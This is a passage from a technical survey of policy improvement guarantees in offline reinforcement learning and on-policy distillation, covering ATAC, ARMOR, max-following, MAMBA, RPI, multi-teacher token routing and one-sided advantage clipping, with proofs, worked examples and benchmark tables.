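| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 111.0 |
| pen-cloned | 56.9 | 39.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 6.6 | 79.2 |
| halfcheetah-random-expert | 1.3 | 92.5 |

CQL improved most on imitation where the data mixed good and bad behaviour, because imitation copies both. Where an expert had collected all the data, there was little to gain, and CQL scored 2.2 points below imitation on halfcheetah. This difference between averages of four runs may be noise. CQL also scored 17.7 points below imitation on pen-cloned, a task for a simulated robot hand, and that difference is less likely to be noise.

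### Relative pessimism

Absolute pessimism, which maximises a low estimate of a policy's own return, can lead a learner to abandon a good baseline. Suppose the data show that an alternative returns 0.6 and that the baseline returns between 0.5 and 0.9. The learner compares the worst cases, 0.6 and 0.5, and picks the alternative. If the baseline's true return is 0.9, the learner's return is now 0.3 lower than the baseline's.

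*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) instead uses relative pessimism, which chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline. The alternative's worst-case gain is −0.3 and the baseline's gain over itself is zero, so the learner keeps the baseline. If the baseline's true return is 0.5, however, the learner misses a gain of 0.1.

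Their algorithm, ATAC, is a game between a policy and a critic, which is a model that estimates action values. For each candidate policy $\pi$, the critic looks for values $f$ that are consistent with the data and make the candidate look as bad as possible next to the baseline. Two quantities define the game:

- The apparent gain $L(\pi,f)$ is the average, over states in the data, of the value $f$ gives to the candidate's actions minus the value it gives to the recorded actions.
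- The inconsistency $E(\pi,f)$ is the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, if $\pi$ acts from there.

The critic picks the $f_\pi$ that minimises $L(\pi,f)+\beta E(\pi,f)$, and ATAC picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $L(\pi,f_\pi)$. A larger weight $\beta$ makes the critic fit the recorded rewards and transitions more closely, which makes the method less pessimistic.

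Cheng and colleagues prove that the result is no worse than the baseline for any $\beta\ge0$. The proof uses the reversed form of the performance difference lemma, which sums over the baseline's states and uses the new policy's action values:

1. The candidate's true action values $Q_\pi$ have zero inconsistency, and by the lemma $L(\pi,Q_\pi)=(1-\gamma)[R(\pi)-R(\pi_b)]$.
2. The critic minimises $L+\beta E$, so its total can't exceed the total for $Q_\pi$. Since $\beta E$ is never negative, $L(\pi,f_\pi)\le L(\pi,Q_\pi)$. The apparent gain therefore never exceeds the true gain.
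3. If the candidate is the baseline itself, the two averages in $L$ are equal and the apparent gain is zero for every critic. The best candidate's apparent gain is therefore at least zero.

Together these give

$$0\ \le\ L(\hat\pi,f_{\hat\pi})\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\bigl[R(\hat\pi)-R(\pi_b)\bigr].$$

The argument holds even at $\beta=0$, when the critic does not use the rewards. Any departure from the baseline might then be a mistake, and with a sufficiently flexible critic the safest policy is one that imitates the baseline.

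CQL doesn't have this property because it reverses the order of the game, first finding a critic that limits the apparent gain of even the best-looking policy and then deriving a policy from it. Without the consistency term, the critic gives every action in a state the same value, so the derived policy is arbitrary.

### What the proof assumes

Step 2 needs a critic that can represent $Q_\pi$. Suppose that in a single state the baseline always takes action A, worth 0.6, and action B is worth 0.4. If every available critic assigns B a higher value than A, B's apparent gain is positive, and ATAC with a small $\beta$ will switch to B and lose 0.2. Cheng and colleagues add an error term to the guarantee for imperfect critics, and part of that term grows in proportion to $\beta$.

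Step 3 requires that the baseline be one of the policies ATAC can choose. This holds when the baseline is the student before the update, because the student can keep its old weights. It may fail when people collected the data. On D4RL's human and cloned datasets for the robot hand, ATAC scored below the data-collecting policy even with a well-tuned $\beta$, as did every other method in the comparison. Cheng and colleagues suspect that human choices depend on more than the current state, so no policy in their class can reproduce them.

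The proof also treats the averages in $L$ and $E$ as exact, which would take unlimited data. With $N$ records, the return can fall below the baseline's by an amount of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+\frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\,d}{(1-\gamma)N},$$

plus an error for imperfect optimisation. The quantity $d$ grows with the logarithm of the number of critics and policies to choose from. "Any $\beta$" therefore becomes any $\beta$ that is small compared with $N$. Ignoring constant factors, with $\gamma=0.99$, returns of at most 1 and $\delta=0.05$, a choice among just a billion combinations of critic and policy needs about 24 million records to limit the first term to 0.1.

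The theory and the practical version also differ in how they optimise the policy. The theorem covers a mixture of all the policies produced during training and requires a policy optimiser whose average shortfall goes to zero. The practical version keeps a single neural network and trains it with a standard optimiser that has no such guarantee.

### ATAC on the benchmark

Cheng and colleagues also built a version of their method with absolute pessimism and tested it and the original on D4RL. They chose $\beta$ separately for each method by running policies in the environment. The scores are medians of ten runs.

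| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| door-expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| pen-human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

Absolute pessimism performed far worse than the data-collecting policy on several datasets, even with its best setting. In theory it is safe only for well-chosen settings, and the experimental results are consistent with this. In one hopper task, the best saved policies from relative pessimism beat the data-collecting policy for every $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, whereas absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range of $\beta$.

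That measure is favourable because it uses the best policy saved during each run. Cheng and colleagues also pooled the policies from every setting, run and stage of training. Leaving out the human and cloned datasets, the median policy beat the data-collecting baseline on 11 of the other 16 datasets. On hopper-medium-replay, the worst 30% of policies scored about 90% or more below the baseline. Some of these came from unfinished training or extreme settings, but someone who picked $\beta$ blindly could have ended up with one.

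These results are now mainly of historical interest. By 2022, ATAC had scored higher than CQL on 16 of the 24 datasets. In *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) describe CQL as often too pessimistic in practice. Their method penalises the values of states, rather than actions, that the data covers poorly, and their safety theorem has the same two parts as CQL's.

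In *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and Yu (2026) still count two problems among the essential limits of the field. Many guarantees assume that the data cover everything the new policy would do, and methods that keep the policy close to the one that collected the data can rule out better policies. Zhu and Yu instead fit a model of the environment and generate new training data by adding the model's past prediction errors to its new predictions. This relaxes the coverage requirement but assumes that the random part of each transition follows the same distribution in every state.

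### When the baseline did not collect the data

ATAC compares the new policy with whichever policy collected the data, so if a student learns from a teacher's log, the guarantee is relative to the teacher. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes weak policy improvement, where the baseline must have collected the data, from strong policy improvement, where the baseline can be any policy the learner can represent. It calls either kind robust if it holds for a range of settings known in advance.

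ARMOR is designed to give the strong and robust kind of guarantee. It replaces ATAC's critic with a model of the environment. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. ARMOR chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline across the models in $\mathcal M$. These papers call the baseline the reference policy.

Petrik and colleagues had the same objective, and their proof of safety does not depend on who collected the data. ARMOR extends the approach to general classes of models and uses neural networks to find approximate solutions.

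*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is no worse than the reference, not even by a small tolerance. The theorem requires that $\mathcal M$ is large enough, that the true environment is among the models considered, and that the learner can represent the reference and query it in any state. Making $\mathcal M$ larger than necessary only makes the method more cautious.

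Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the idea with five cells in a row. The learner starts in the middle, and the left end gives a reward of 0.1 while the right end gives a reward of 1. The data contain only moves to the left, but the reference policy always goes right. An ordinary offline method would go left, because nothing in the data supports going right. But one plausible model has a large reward at the right end, and in that model a policy that goes left does much worse than the reference. The learner can guarantee that it does no worse than the reference only by copying it where data are missing.

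In the two-route task, one lucky use of the student's method X in the teacher's log caused SPIBB to always take the difficult route, even though X works only 10% of the time. The student takes the difficult route 10% of the time. Suppose the log is enough to establish that the safe route and the teacher's method Y each succeed 90% of the time, but X's success rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

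With the student as its reference, ARMOR rejects SPIBB's choice because X might never work. It also does not replace X with Y, because X might always work, in which case the student would lose 0.01. The policy with the largest guaranteed gain takes the difficult route with X exactly as often as before, so the student stays at 0.82. If further data showed that X works at most half the time, ARMOR could drop X for a guaranteed gain of 0.04 and a true gain of 0.08. ARMOR can therefore protect the student without data on the student's own habits, but it needs such data to improve the student.

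Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a reference policy by imitating an expert, then gave ARMOR 14 datasets from other sources, mostly of lower quality. On 12 of the 14, this reference outperformed the policy ARMOR learned when its reference only imitated the dataset. When ARMOR used the expert-trained reference, it did no worse than that reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on 5. "No worse" is a lenient standard because it required only overlapping confidence intervals. The learned policy also added a correction to the reference's action, so it could match the reference by making no correction. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not hold if training fails to find a model in which the candidate policy performs badly enough.

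If the reference is the best policy in even one plausible environment, no alternative can beat it there, so none has a positive guaranteed gain. Xie and colleagues show that this rules out a guaranteed gain from running ARMOR again on its own output, or from using a policy that maximises the worst-case return as the reference. They conclude that choosing a reference means choosing the goal of learning, and the reference need not be good. In the row of five cells, if the right end paid nothing, ARMOR would still go right, because the data can't exclude a reward of 1 there. It would earn 0, like its reference, although the data show that going left pays 0.1.

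## Choosing between teachers and the student state by state

ARMOR compares every candidate with a single reference policy, but a developer often has several teachers with different strengths, and the student may beat all of them at some things. One approach is to follow whichever policy does best from the current state. If the developer knows the exact value of every policy in every state, the resulting policy is provably no worse than any of them. This guarantee may not hold when the values are only estimates, or when the student takes a teacher's advice but has to finish the task without the teacher.

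### Max-following

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, study a learner that can act for a while, hand over to a teacher and observe the reward that the teacher then earns. The simplest way to combine $K$ teachers $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ is the uniform mixture, which picks one at random at every step:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \pi^k(a\mid s).$$

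One bad teacher can ruin a policy that picks a teacher at random at each step. If a task needs ten correct steps, and one teacher always gets them right while the other never does, picking between them with equal probability succeeds about once in a thousand tries. Using only the teacher with the highest return avoids this but loses whatever the other teachers do better. Cheng and colleagues describe a task where two teachers each earn 0.5, while switching between them once earns 0.75 and switching twice earns 1.

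Max-following chooses the teacher with the highest value in the current state:

$$\pi_{\text{follow}}(a\mid s)=\pi^{k(s)}(a\mid s),\qquad k(s)=\arg\max_k V^k(s),$$

where $V^k(s)$ is the expected reward if teacher $k$ finishes the task from $s$. Suppose a student has to set up an equation and then solve it. Teacher A is good at the first step and teacher B at the second.

| Policy | Sets up correctly | Solves a correct set-up | Return |
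|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Teacher B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| Max-following | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

At the start, A has the higher value (0.54 against 0.45), so max-following uses A's set-up. After a correct set-up, B has the higher value (0.9 against 0.6), so max-following switches to B.

The proof that max-following is at least as good as every teacher uses the largest of the teachers' values as a yardstick, $f(s)=\max_k V^k(s)$:

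1. The performance difference lemma also works with $f$ in place of a policy's value, because the intermediate terms cancel in the same way. The return of any policy minus the average of $f$ over start states is the expected sum of $A_f(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r+f(s')-f(s)]$ over the steps the policy takes.
2. In state $s$, let $k$ be the best teacher, so that $f(s)=V^k(s)$. Max-following takes $k$'s action.
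3. By the definition of a value, $r+V^k(s')$ averages to $V^k(s)$ under $k$'s action.
4. In the next state, $f(s')$ is at least $V^k(s')$, because $k$ is one of the teachers in the maximum. The expected $A_f$ is therefore never negative.
5. No step contributes a loss, so the value of max-following is at least $f(s)$ in every state, and $f(s)$ is at least the value of every teacher.

In the example, the first step contributes $0.9\times0.9-0.54=0.27$ and the second contributes zero, which gives the gain from 0.54 to 0.81.

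This is the strong version of "no worse", which holds in every state. In the earlier example with arithmetic and drug-dose questions, max-following uses the better policy for each group. It scores 70% and 80%, for a return of 0.71, and does no worse than the baseline on either group.

### Max-aggregation

Max-following can get worse when one of its teachers improves. If teacher B gets better at setting up equations, from 50% to 70%, its return rises to 0.63 and overtakes A's. Max-following then uses B from the start, and its return falls from 0.81 to 0.63. The guarantee still holds, since 0.63 equals the best teacher's return.

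Max-aggregation looks one step ahead by taking the action with the largest $A_f(s,a)$, which scores each action by the best teacher available afterwards. A's set-up is worth $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ and B's is worth $0.7\times0.9=0.63$, so max-aggregation uses A's and keeps the return of 0.81. The same proof applies, because the largest $A_f$ is at least as large as that of the action max-following takes. With only one teacher, max-following copies that teacher, while max-aggregation performs an ordinary policy improvement step on it.

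Neither rule is always better. Cheng and colleagues construct a decision tree where max-following finds the best possible outcome and max-aggregation earns only 0.75, then swap some rewards so that max-aggregation does better. The yardstick is calculated as if a single teacher finishes the task, but both rules keep switching teachers, so it can be a poor estimate of what they earn.

### Adding the student to the set

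Both rules choose only among the teachers. A student that gets each step right 95% of the time has a return of 0.90, and following the original teachers A and B would lower it to 0.81. In *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) close this gap by adding the student $S$ to the set:

$$f^+(s)=\max\{V^1(s),\dots,V^K(s),V_S(s)\}.$$

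The five steps above then also apply to the student. In every state $s$, max-following over the larger set has a value of at least $f^+(s)$, which is at least $V_S(s)$. This holds however bad the teachers are. If there are no teachers, max-following returns the student unchanged, and max-aggregation becomes ordinary policy improvement.

Adding the student to the set raises the guaranteed minimum but doesn't always raise the return. Suppose the student sets up 80% of equations correctly and solves 95% of those, for a return of 0.76. The student beats both original teachers in both states, so max-following uses it throughout and earns 0.76, compared with 0.81 without the student in the set. This contradicts a remark by Liu and colleagues that max-following over the larger set is better wherever the student beats every teacher. In this example, max-aggregation avoids the problem by combining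 A's set-up with the student's solution, for a return of 0.855.

### Whether the teacher or the student carries on

A teacher can be better than the student in a state $s$ in two senses. If the teacher takes over permanently from $s$, the gain is $V_T(s)-V_S(s)$. If the teacher picks one action and the student picks the rest, the gain is $\sum_a T(a\mid s)A_S(s,a)$, the student's advantage function averaged over the teacher's action distribution.

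At the start of the two-route task, the gain is +0.08 if the teacher keeps acting but −0.64 if the student takes over, because the student usually fails on the difficult route. Max-following uses +0.08. This is safe as long as the teacher is still available on the difficult route or the student has learned to act exactly like the teacher there, but neither is true when a half-trained student acts alone.

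Cheng and colleagues' training algorithm, MAMBA, can mix the two senses. It scores an action by the rewards the student earns over the next few steps plus the yardstick value of the state it then reaches. A setting $\lambda$ controls how many steps the student takes before MAMBA uses the yardstick value. At $\lambda=0$ the student takes one step, as in max-aggregation. At $\lambda=1$ it finishes the task, which makes the method ordinary reinforcement learning. At $\lambda=0.9$ it takes ten steps on average, a small part of a thousand-token response.

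Training with a low $\lambda$ can still make the student worse, even when the yardstick includes the student. Suppose the student succeeds 80% of the time on the safe route and never on the difficult one, where it always uses a method that doesn't work. The teacher succeeds on the difficult route 90% of the time. The yardstick is then 0.9 for the difficult route and 0.8 for the safe one, so training with $\lambda=0$ pushes the student towards the difficult route. The student never tries the teacher's method there, so it can't learn it from its own samples, and its return falls towards zero.

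Training a teacher on the student's partial answers, as in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, improves the teacher only in the first sense. The reward depends on how the teacher itself continues the answer, so it doesn't measure whether a single teacher token helps when the student writes the rest.

### Estimated values

In practice nobody knows the exact values. If every estimate is within $e$ of the true value, the policy with the highest estimate is at most $2e$ worse than the best one, so step 4 of the proof must allow for a loss of up to $2e$ at each choice. These losses add up over a response, as they do with estimated advantages, so switching between policies at a few points is much safer than switching at every token. For example, if $e$ is 0.01, the total loss from five choices is at most 0.1.

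*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for estimates that are accurate on average. Its algorithm, MaxIteration, estimates every teacher's value in the start states, follows the teacher with the highest estimate for one step, then repeats this in the states it reaches. To lose no more than about $\varepsilon$ relative to the best of $K$ teachers over $H$ steps, the estimates need a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^3/(KH^4)$. With three teachers, 100 steps and a tolerated loss of 1 on a scale of 0 to 100, the typical error has to be around 0.00006, ignoring constant factors.

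This guarantee protects only the best single teacher's return. Hussing and colleagues give an example where exact max-following earns almost the maximum, but an arbitrarily small error reduces its return to zero. The guarantee still holds because neither teacher earns much alone. They also show that if no teacher can solve a problem alone, all their values tie at zero, and max-following has no basis for choosing among them even if a combination would succeed.

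For a student in training, Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the best of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ from $N$ rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_n R(\pi_n)\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[f(s_0)]+\mathbb{E}[\Delta_N-\epsilon_N]-O\!\left(\beta+\sqrt{\nu/N}\right).$$

Here $\Delta_N$ is the improvement that max-aggregation offers over the yardstick in the states the student visits, and it is never negative. The shortfall $\epsilon_N$ is positive if the student can't represent max-aggregation. The last two terms come from the bias $\beta$ and variance $\nu$ of the updates. More training reduces the effect of the variance, but not the bias from wrong teacher values.

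Liu and colleagues replace $f$ with a benchmark that includes the student from a fixed earlier round. This raises the bound but adds less protection than it seems to. The policies on the left side of the bound already include the student from before training, so the best of them can't be worse than that student, whatever the teachers do. It is hard to find out which policy is best, and doing so takes the kind of test described earlier.

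Robust policy improvement (RPI) trains five networks to estimate each policy's value and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. When RPI chooses which policy will finish a practice run, it uses a high estimate for each teacher and a low one for the student. This optimism about teachers is meant to collect data where a teacher might be better. For the training signal, RPI uses the highest average prediction, unless the spread for that policy exceeds a threshold, in which case it uses the student's value.

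### Results in simulated control

Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks with up to eight partly trained teachers. Adding teachers that were strictly worse than the first sped up learning, but the benefit shrank in the more complex tasks, where MAMBA had to learn more value estimates from the same amount of practice. On a pole-balancing task with one teacher, $\lambda=0$ beat the teacher but stayed below the optimum, and $\lambda=0.9$ did best.

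MAMBA chooses which teacher to practise with at random. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) introduces MAPS, which chooses the teacher with the highest plausible value. With three teachers, two of them worse than the best by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, the paper's formula gives about 800 visits to a state to find the best one with 95% confidence, compared with 2,500 for random choice (again ignoring constants). MAPS beat MAMBA and the best teacher on three of four tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that it failed on the fourth because good teachers rarely visit the bad states a beginner reaches, so the teachers' values there are hard to estimate. They later found that a mediocre teacher helped RPI more than a near-optimal one on a running task.

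Hussing and colleagues tested a simplified MaxIteration on robot-arm tasks, using two teachers trained on related tasks. The algorithm did at least as well as the better teacher every time, and sometimes succeeded where neither teacher could.

Liu and colleagues compared RPI with five other methods on eight tasks, using three teachers and five runs per task. RPI came first on all eight. However, they scored each method by its best return so far, which hides any later decline. MAPS also overtook RPI on one task when it had about twice as much data. With no teachers, RPI performed about as well as the reinforcement learning method it builds on.

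A test of the uncertainty threshold is more informative about harm. The training signal always uses the student's own value at a threshold of 0, but uses even very uncertain teacher values at a threshold of 5.

| Task | Return, threshold 0 | Return, threshold 0.5 | Return, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 252.7 | 291.2 | 81.3 |
| Walker | 328.7 | 402.2 | 38.2 |
| Pendulum | 34.2 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
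| Cartpole | 445.7 | 670.4 | 303.2 |

On three of the four tasks, trusting uncertain teacher values gave a much lower return than ignoring the teachers in the training signal. Including the student in the set did not prevent this, because a teacher whose value is overestimated still ranks above the student. The best threshold also differed between tasks, so a user can't tell in advance which setting is safe.

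### Language models as teachers

Recent work applies the idea to on-policy distillation by choosing a teacher for each token, but without estimating values. *Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule that favours the teacher most confident about the next token with one that favours the teacher whose token probabilities are closest to the student's. The paper describes confidence as a proxy for how well the teacher would continue from there, which works only if that confidence is justified.

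Their theory splits the student's distance from an ideal policy into the teacher's distance from the ideal and the student's distance from the teacher. They prove that with the best token-by-token choice, a formula for the second part is no larger than with any single teacher. This doesn't guarantee a better student, because for a given student the two parts always add up to the same total, so a smaller second part may just mean a worse teacher.

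In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student was trained to write GPU programs with two teachers, a specialist in such programs and a larger reasoning model. The student was then tested on 100 problems.

| Student | Correct on one try | Correct within 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 9.6% | 53% |
| Specialist only | 4.5% | 49% |
| Reasoning model only | 6.1% | 42% |
| Reasoning model for the reasoning, specialist for the code | 9.1% | 46% |
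| Closest teacher at each token | 14.3% | 69% |
| Most confident teacher at each token | 22.4% | 82% |

Each teacher alone made the student worse, and so did dividing the work between the teachers in a way that looked sensible. Choosing the teacher by confidence more than doubled the student's score on a single try. But when each prompt combined a maths problem with a GPU program, choosing the closest teacher did better, with 4.4% of responses fully correct, compared with 2.4% when choosing by confidence and 1.8% before distillation.

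*MOPD-Router* (2026) found that confidence was an unreliable way to weight three teachers, one each for maths, code and instruction following. The maths teacher was consistently the most confident, so it received too much weight. With a 4-billion-parameter student and unlabelled training prompts, the confidence rule raised the average over nine benchmarks from 36.0 to 48.1. However, it lowered the two instruction-following scores, from 81.9 to 78.2 and from 24.1 to 20.1.

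The paper's own rule, ExpertAlign, keeps a teacher's signal only if it points in the same direction as the change that specialist training made to that teacher. If no teacher qualifies, the student receives no signal for that token. ExpertAlign raised the same average to 53.8 and slightly improved both instruction-following scores. Withholding the signal at some tokens resembles adding the student to the set of policies to choose from, but ExpertAlign never checks whether the student would do better than the teachers.

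A direct check would require sampling continuations from the student and every teacher at the same point in a response, and scoring them with a verifier. Estimating one policy's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 continuations, by Hoeffding's inequality. Developers might have enough compute to do that at a few points in a response, but hardly at every token.

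## One-sided clipping of the teacher's signal

Max-following chooses whichever policy would do best if it finished the task, but a student has to finish its own responses. A teacher's action therefore helps only if it has a positive advantage for the student. One-sided clipping keeps the teacher's advice on those actions and discards the rest. This rule can't make the student worse, however bad the teacher is, provided the advantages are exact and each state is updated separately.

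### The rule and its proof

Write $S$ for the student, $T$ for the teacher and $A$ for the student's advantage. In each state, every action gets the weight

$$w(a) = T(a)\,\max(A(a),\,0).$$

An action has a large weight if the teacher recommends it and it also helps the student. The update raises the probabilities of heavily weighted actions, with a penalty for moving away from the current student. In each state it picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

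$$\sum_a w(a)\log\pi(a) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,\pi).$$

The proof that this is safe has four steps:

1. Up to a constant, the objective equals $\frac1\eta\sum_a [S(a)+\eta w(a)]\log\pi(a)$.
2. A sum of this form, with non-negative coefficients, is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the coefficients. If $W$ is the sum of the weights, the new policy is
$$S'(a)=\frac{S(a)+\eta w(a)}{1+\eta W}.$$
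3. The student's advantages average to zero under its own choices, so the $S(a)$ terms add nothing to the new policy's expected advantage. Only actions with a positive advantage have a weight, so
$$\sum_a S'(a)A(a)=\frac{\eta\sum_a T(a)\max(A(a),0)^2}{1+\eta W}\ \ge\ 0.$$
4. This holds in every state, so by the performance difference lemma the return can't fall from any starting point.

The proof doesn't require a good teacher. If the teacher recommends only harmful actions, every weight is zero and the student doesn't change.

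In the three-action bandit, where a reverse-KL step lowered the return from 0.35 to 0.30, the student's advantages are 0.65, 0.15 and −0.35. The weights are therefore 0.325, 0.00015 and 0. With $\eta=0.1$, the student's probabilities become 0.080, 0.581 and 0.339, and the return rises to 0.370.

In the two-route task, a forward-KL step with $\eta=0.1$ lowers the return from 0.82 to 0.77, while the one-sided rule raises it to 0.83. The rule discards the teacher's harmful signal to take the difficult route, but when the student is on that route, it still learns from the teacher how to finish it.

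Advantages change as the student learns, so training must re-estimate them after each update. If it keeps using the original student's advantages, the return still can't fall below the original student's, but a later update can undo part of an earlier gain. With those advantages, the difficult route also stays blocked after the student has learned to finish it.

The idea is older than language-model distillation. In 2018 Ashvin Nair and colleagues introduced the Q-filter for simulated robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. The robot imitates a demonstrated action only if it estimates a higher value for that action than for its own choice. That year Junhyuk Oh and colleagues proposed self-imitation learning, in which the learner has no teacher and imitates its own past actions with weight $\max(R-V(s),0)$, where $R$ is the reward that followed the action. Both methods filter with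 learned value estimates, so the proof above doesn't cover them.

### Keeping the negative weights

Sabbaghi and colleagues use the signed weight $T(a)A(a)$ in a method they call advantage-based on-policy distillation (AOPD). Their method also pushes the student away from actions that the teacher recommends but that would hurt this student. The same derivation gives a new policy proportional to $S(a)+\eta T(a)A(a)$, with an expected advantage of

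$$\frac{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}[A(a)^2]}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}[A(a)]}.$$

Under their theorem, this is never negative when $\eta$ is small enough, so the return can't fall. In the bandit, the signed weights raise the return to 0.377.

The step has to be small because every coefficient $S(a)+\eta T(a)A(a)$ must stay positive. If one turns negative, the objective grows without limit as that action's probability goes to zero, so no policy maximizes it. Suppose the student gives a token 0.1%, the teacher gives it 50%, and the token's advantage is −0.5. Then $\eta$ has to be below 0.004, and a single token like this limits the step size for the whole update.

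Without negative weights, every coefficient is at least $S(a)$, so any step size is safe. Sabbaghi and colleagues note that their proof needs only non-negative teacher weights and positive coefficients. It therefore covers the one-sided rule, which is equivalent to setting the teacher's probability to zero on every action with a negative advantage.

Dropping the negative weights also loses information. The table gives the return in the two-route task after one step from 0.82.

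| Step size $\eta$ | One-sided weights | Signed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.87 | no valid update |
| 10 | 0.94 | no valid update |

At $\eta=0.1$, the signed weights cut the student's use of the difficult route from 10% to 3.8%. The one-sided rule leaves it at almost exactly 10%, because this rule lowers the probability of a bad action only by raising the probabilities of others, and the teacher seldom recommends the safe route. But the signed update stops working above $\eta=0.154$, while the one-sided rule can take much larger steps and reaches a higher return.

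Sabbaghi and colleagues also give a version with a less restrictive limit on the step size. They cap the teacher's probability by replacing it with $\min\{T(a),\,cS(a)\}$ for some $c\ge1$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no advantage is below −1, so the update takes at most $\eta cS(a)$ from any action. Their corollary states that the return then can't fall if $\eta<1/c$. They used $c=4$, which allows $\eta<0.25$, and found that training fluctuated much more without the cap.

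The cap has its largest effect on actions the student rarely takes, where a teacher can often help most. In the bandit, it lowers the teacher's weight on the good action from 0.5 to 0.2 and the return after one step from 0.377 to 0.365.

### Learning from whole responses

Signed weights have a practical benefit as well, because AOPD doesn't need a separate advantage estimate for each token. Suppose a response of $H$ tokens earns reward $R$, and other responses to the same prompt average $b$. AOPD then maximises

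$$\frac{R-b}{H}\sum_{t}\left[\frac{T(a_t)}{S(a_t)}\log\pi(a_t)-\sum_a T(a)\log\pi(a)\right].$$

On average over many responses, this equals the objective with exact advantages. The first term supplies the action values and the second subtracts the state values. The method works because the signed weights are proportional to the advantages, so errors cancel in the average. Errors don't cancel after clipping, so a one-sided rule first needs a good estimate of each action's advantage. AOPD needs the student to be able to sample every token the teacher might choose, so Sabbaghi and colleagues switched off the usual sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens.

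They tested AOPD on Qwen students in maths, coding, biology and medicine. In the runs where the teacher was a copy of the student with privileged information, standard distillation left 6 of the 20 reported benchmark scores below the student's starting score, and AOPD left 1 of 20. The one score that fell under AOPD went from 36% to 32% on 50 biology questions, a difference of two questions.

When a response fails, AOPD lowers the probability of the student's tokens, more strongly if the teacher also favours them, and raises the probability of the teacher's alternatives. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) instead weights tokens by the teacher's preference only in successful responses. In failed ones it gives every token a weight of one, because a stronger penalty on the teacher's preferred tokens would teach the student to avoid them. AOPD's approach is right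 on average, since good tokens lead to success more often than bad ones, but in any single response it may penalise a good token for a mistake that came later.

An experiment in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) suggests that negative signals alone can account for some of the gains from distillation. The experiment replaced the teacher's signal with the same fixed value for every selected token in the responses of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student. At −0.5, the student's score on a maths competition rose steadily. At +0.2, the student collapsed within 40 training steps and wrote mostly garbled text. One-sided clipping discards all negative signals, so it may miss the gains they produce. The collapse is weaker evidence against one-sided clipping, because the fixed positive signal reinforced helpful and harmful tokens alike.

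### Errors in the advantages

In practice the advantages are estimates. Suppose each estimate $\hat A(a)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true advantage. We can restore the guarantee by subtracting $\varepsilon$ before clipping:

$$w(a)=T(a)\max(\hat A(a)-\varepsilon,\,0).$$

Only actions with a positive true advantage can now have a weight, so the proof holds again. Any larger threshold works too.

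The threshold removes much of the teacher's signal in long responses, because most tokens have small advantages. Along a response that the student writes, the advantages add up to the reward minus its expected value at the start. They are also uncorrelated, so the expected sum of their squares equals the variance of the reward, which is at most 0.25 for rewards between 0 and 1. An advantage is sure to pass the threshold only if it exceeds $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, at most 25 of the student's own tokens per response do so on average, however long the response is.

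In a response of 1,000 tokens, the root mean square advantage is at most 0.016. Estimating a single action value to within 0.016 with 95% confidence takes more than 7,000 continuations by Hoeffding's inequality. The teacher's suggestions can have larger advantages if the student rarely chooses them, but the threshold will still block some useful ones.

Without a threshold, some harmful actions get through, but none with a true advantage below $-\varepsilon$. The new policy is a mixture,

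$$S'(a)=(1-m)\,S(a)+m\,\frac{w(a)}{W},\qquad m=\frac{\eta W}{1+\eta W},$$

where $m$ is the share of probability that the update moves. The student's part has an expected advantage of zero and the other part has at least $-\varepsilon$, so each step loses at most $\varepsilon m$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $m=0.5\%$, a response of 1,000 tokens loses at most 0.25.

A second bound is often tighter. If an action has a true advantage of $-x$ but looks helpful, its estimate is at most $\varepsilon-x$, so more harmful mistakes get smaller weights. The product $x(\varepsilon-x)$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/4$, so each step loses at most $\eta\varepsilon^2/4$. With $\eta=0.1$, the total loss over 1,000 tokens is at most about 0.06.

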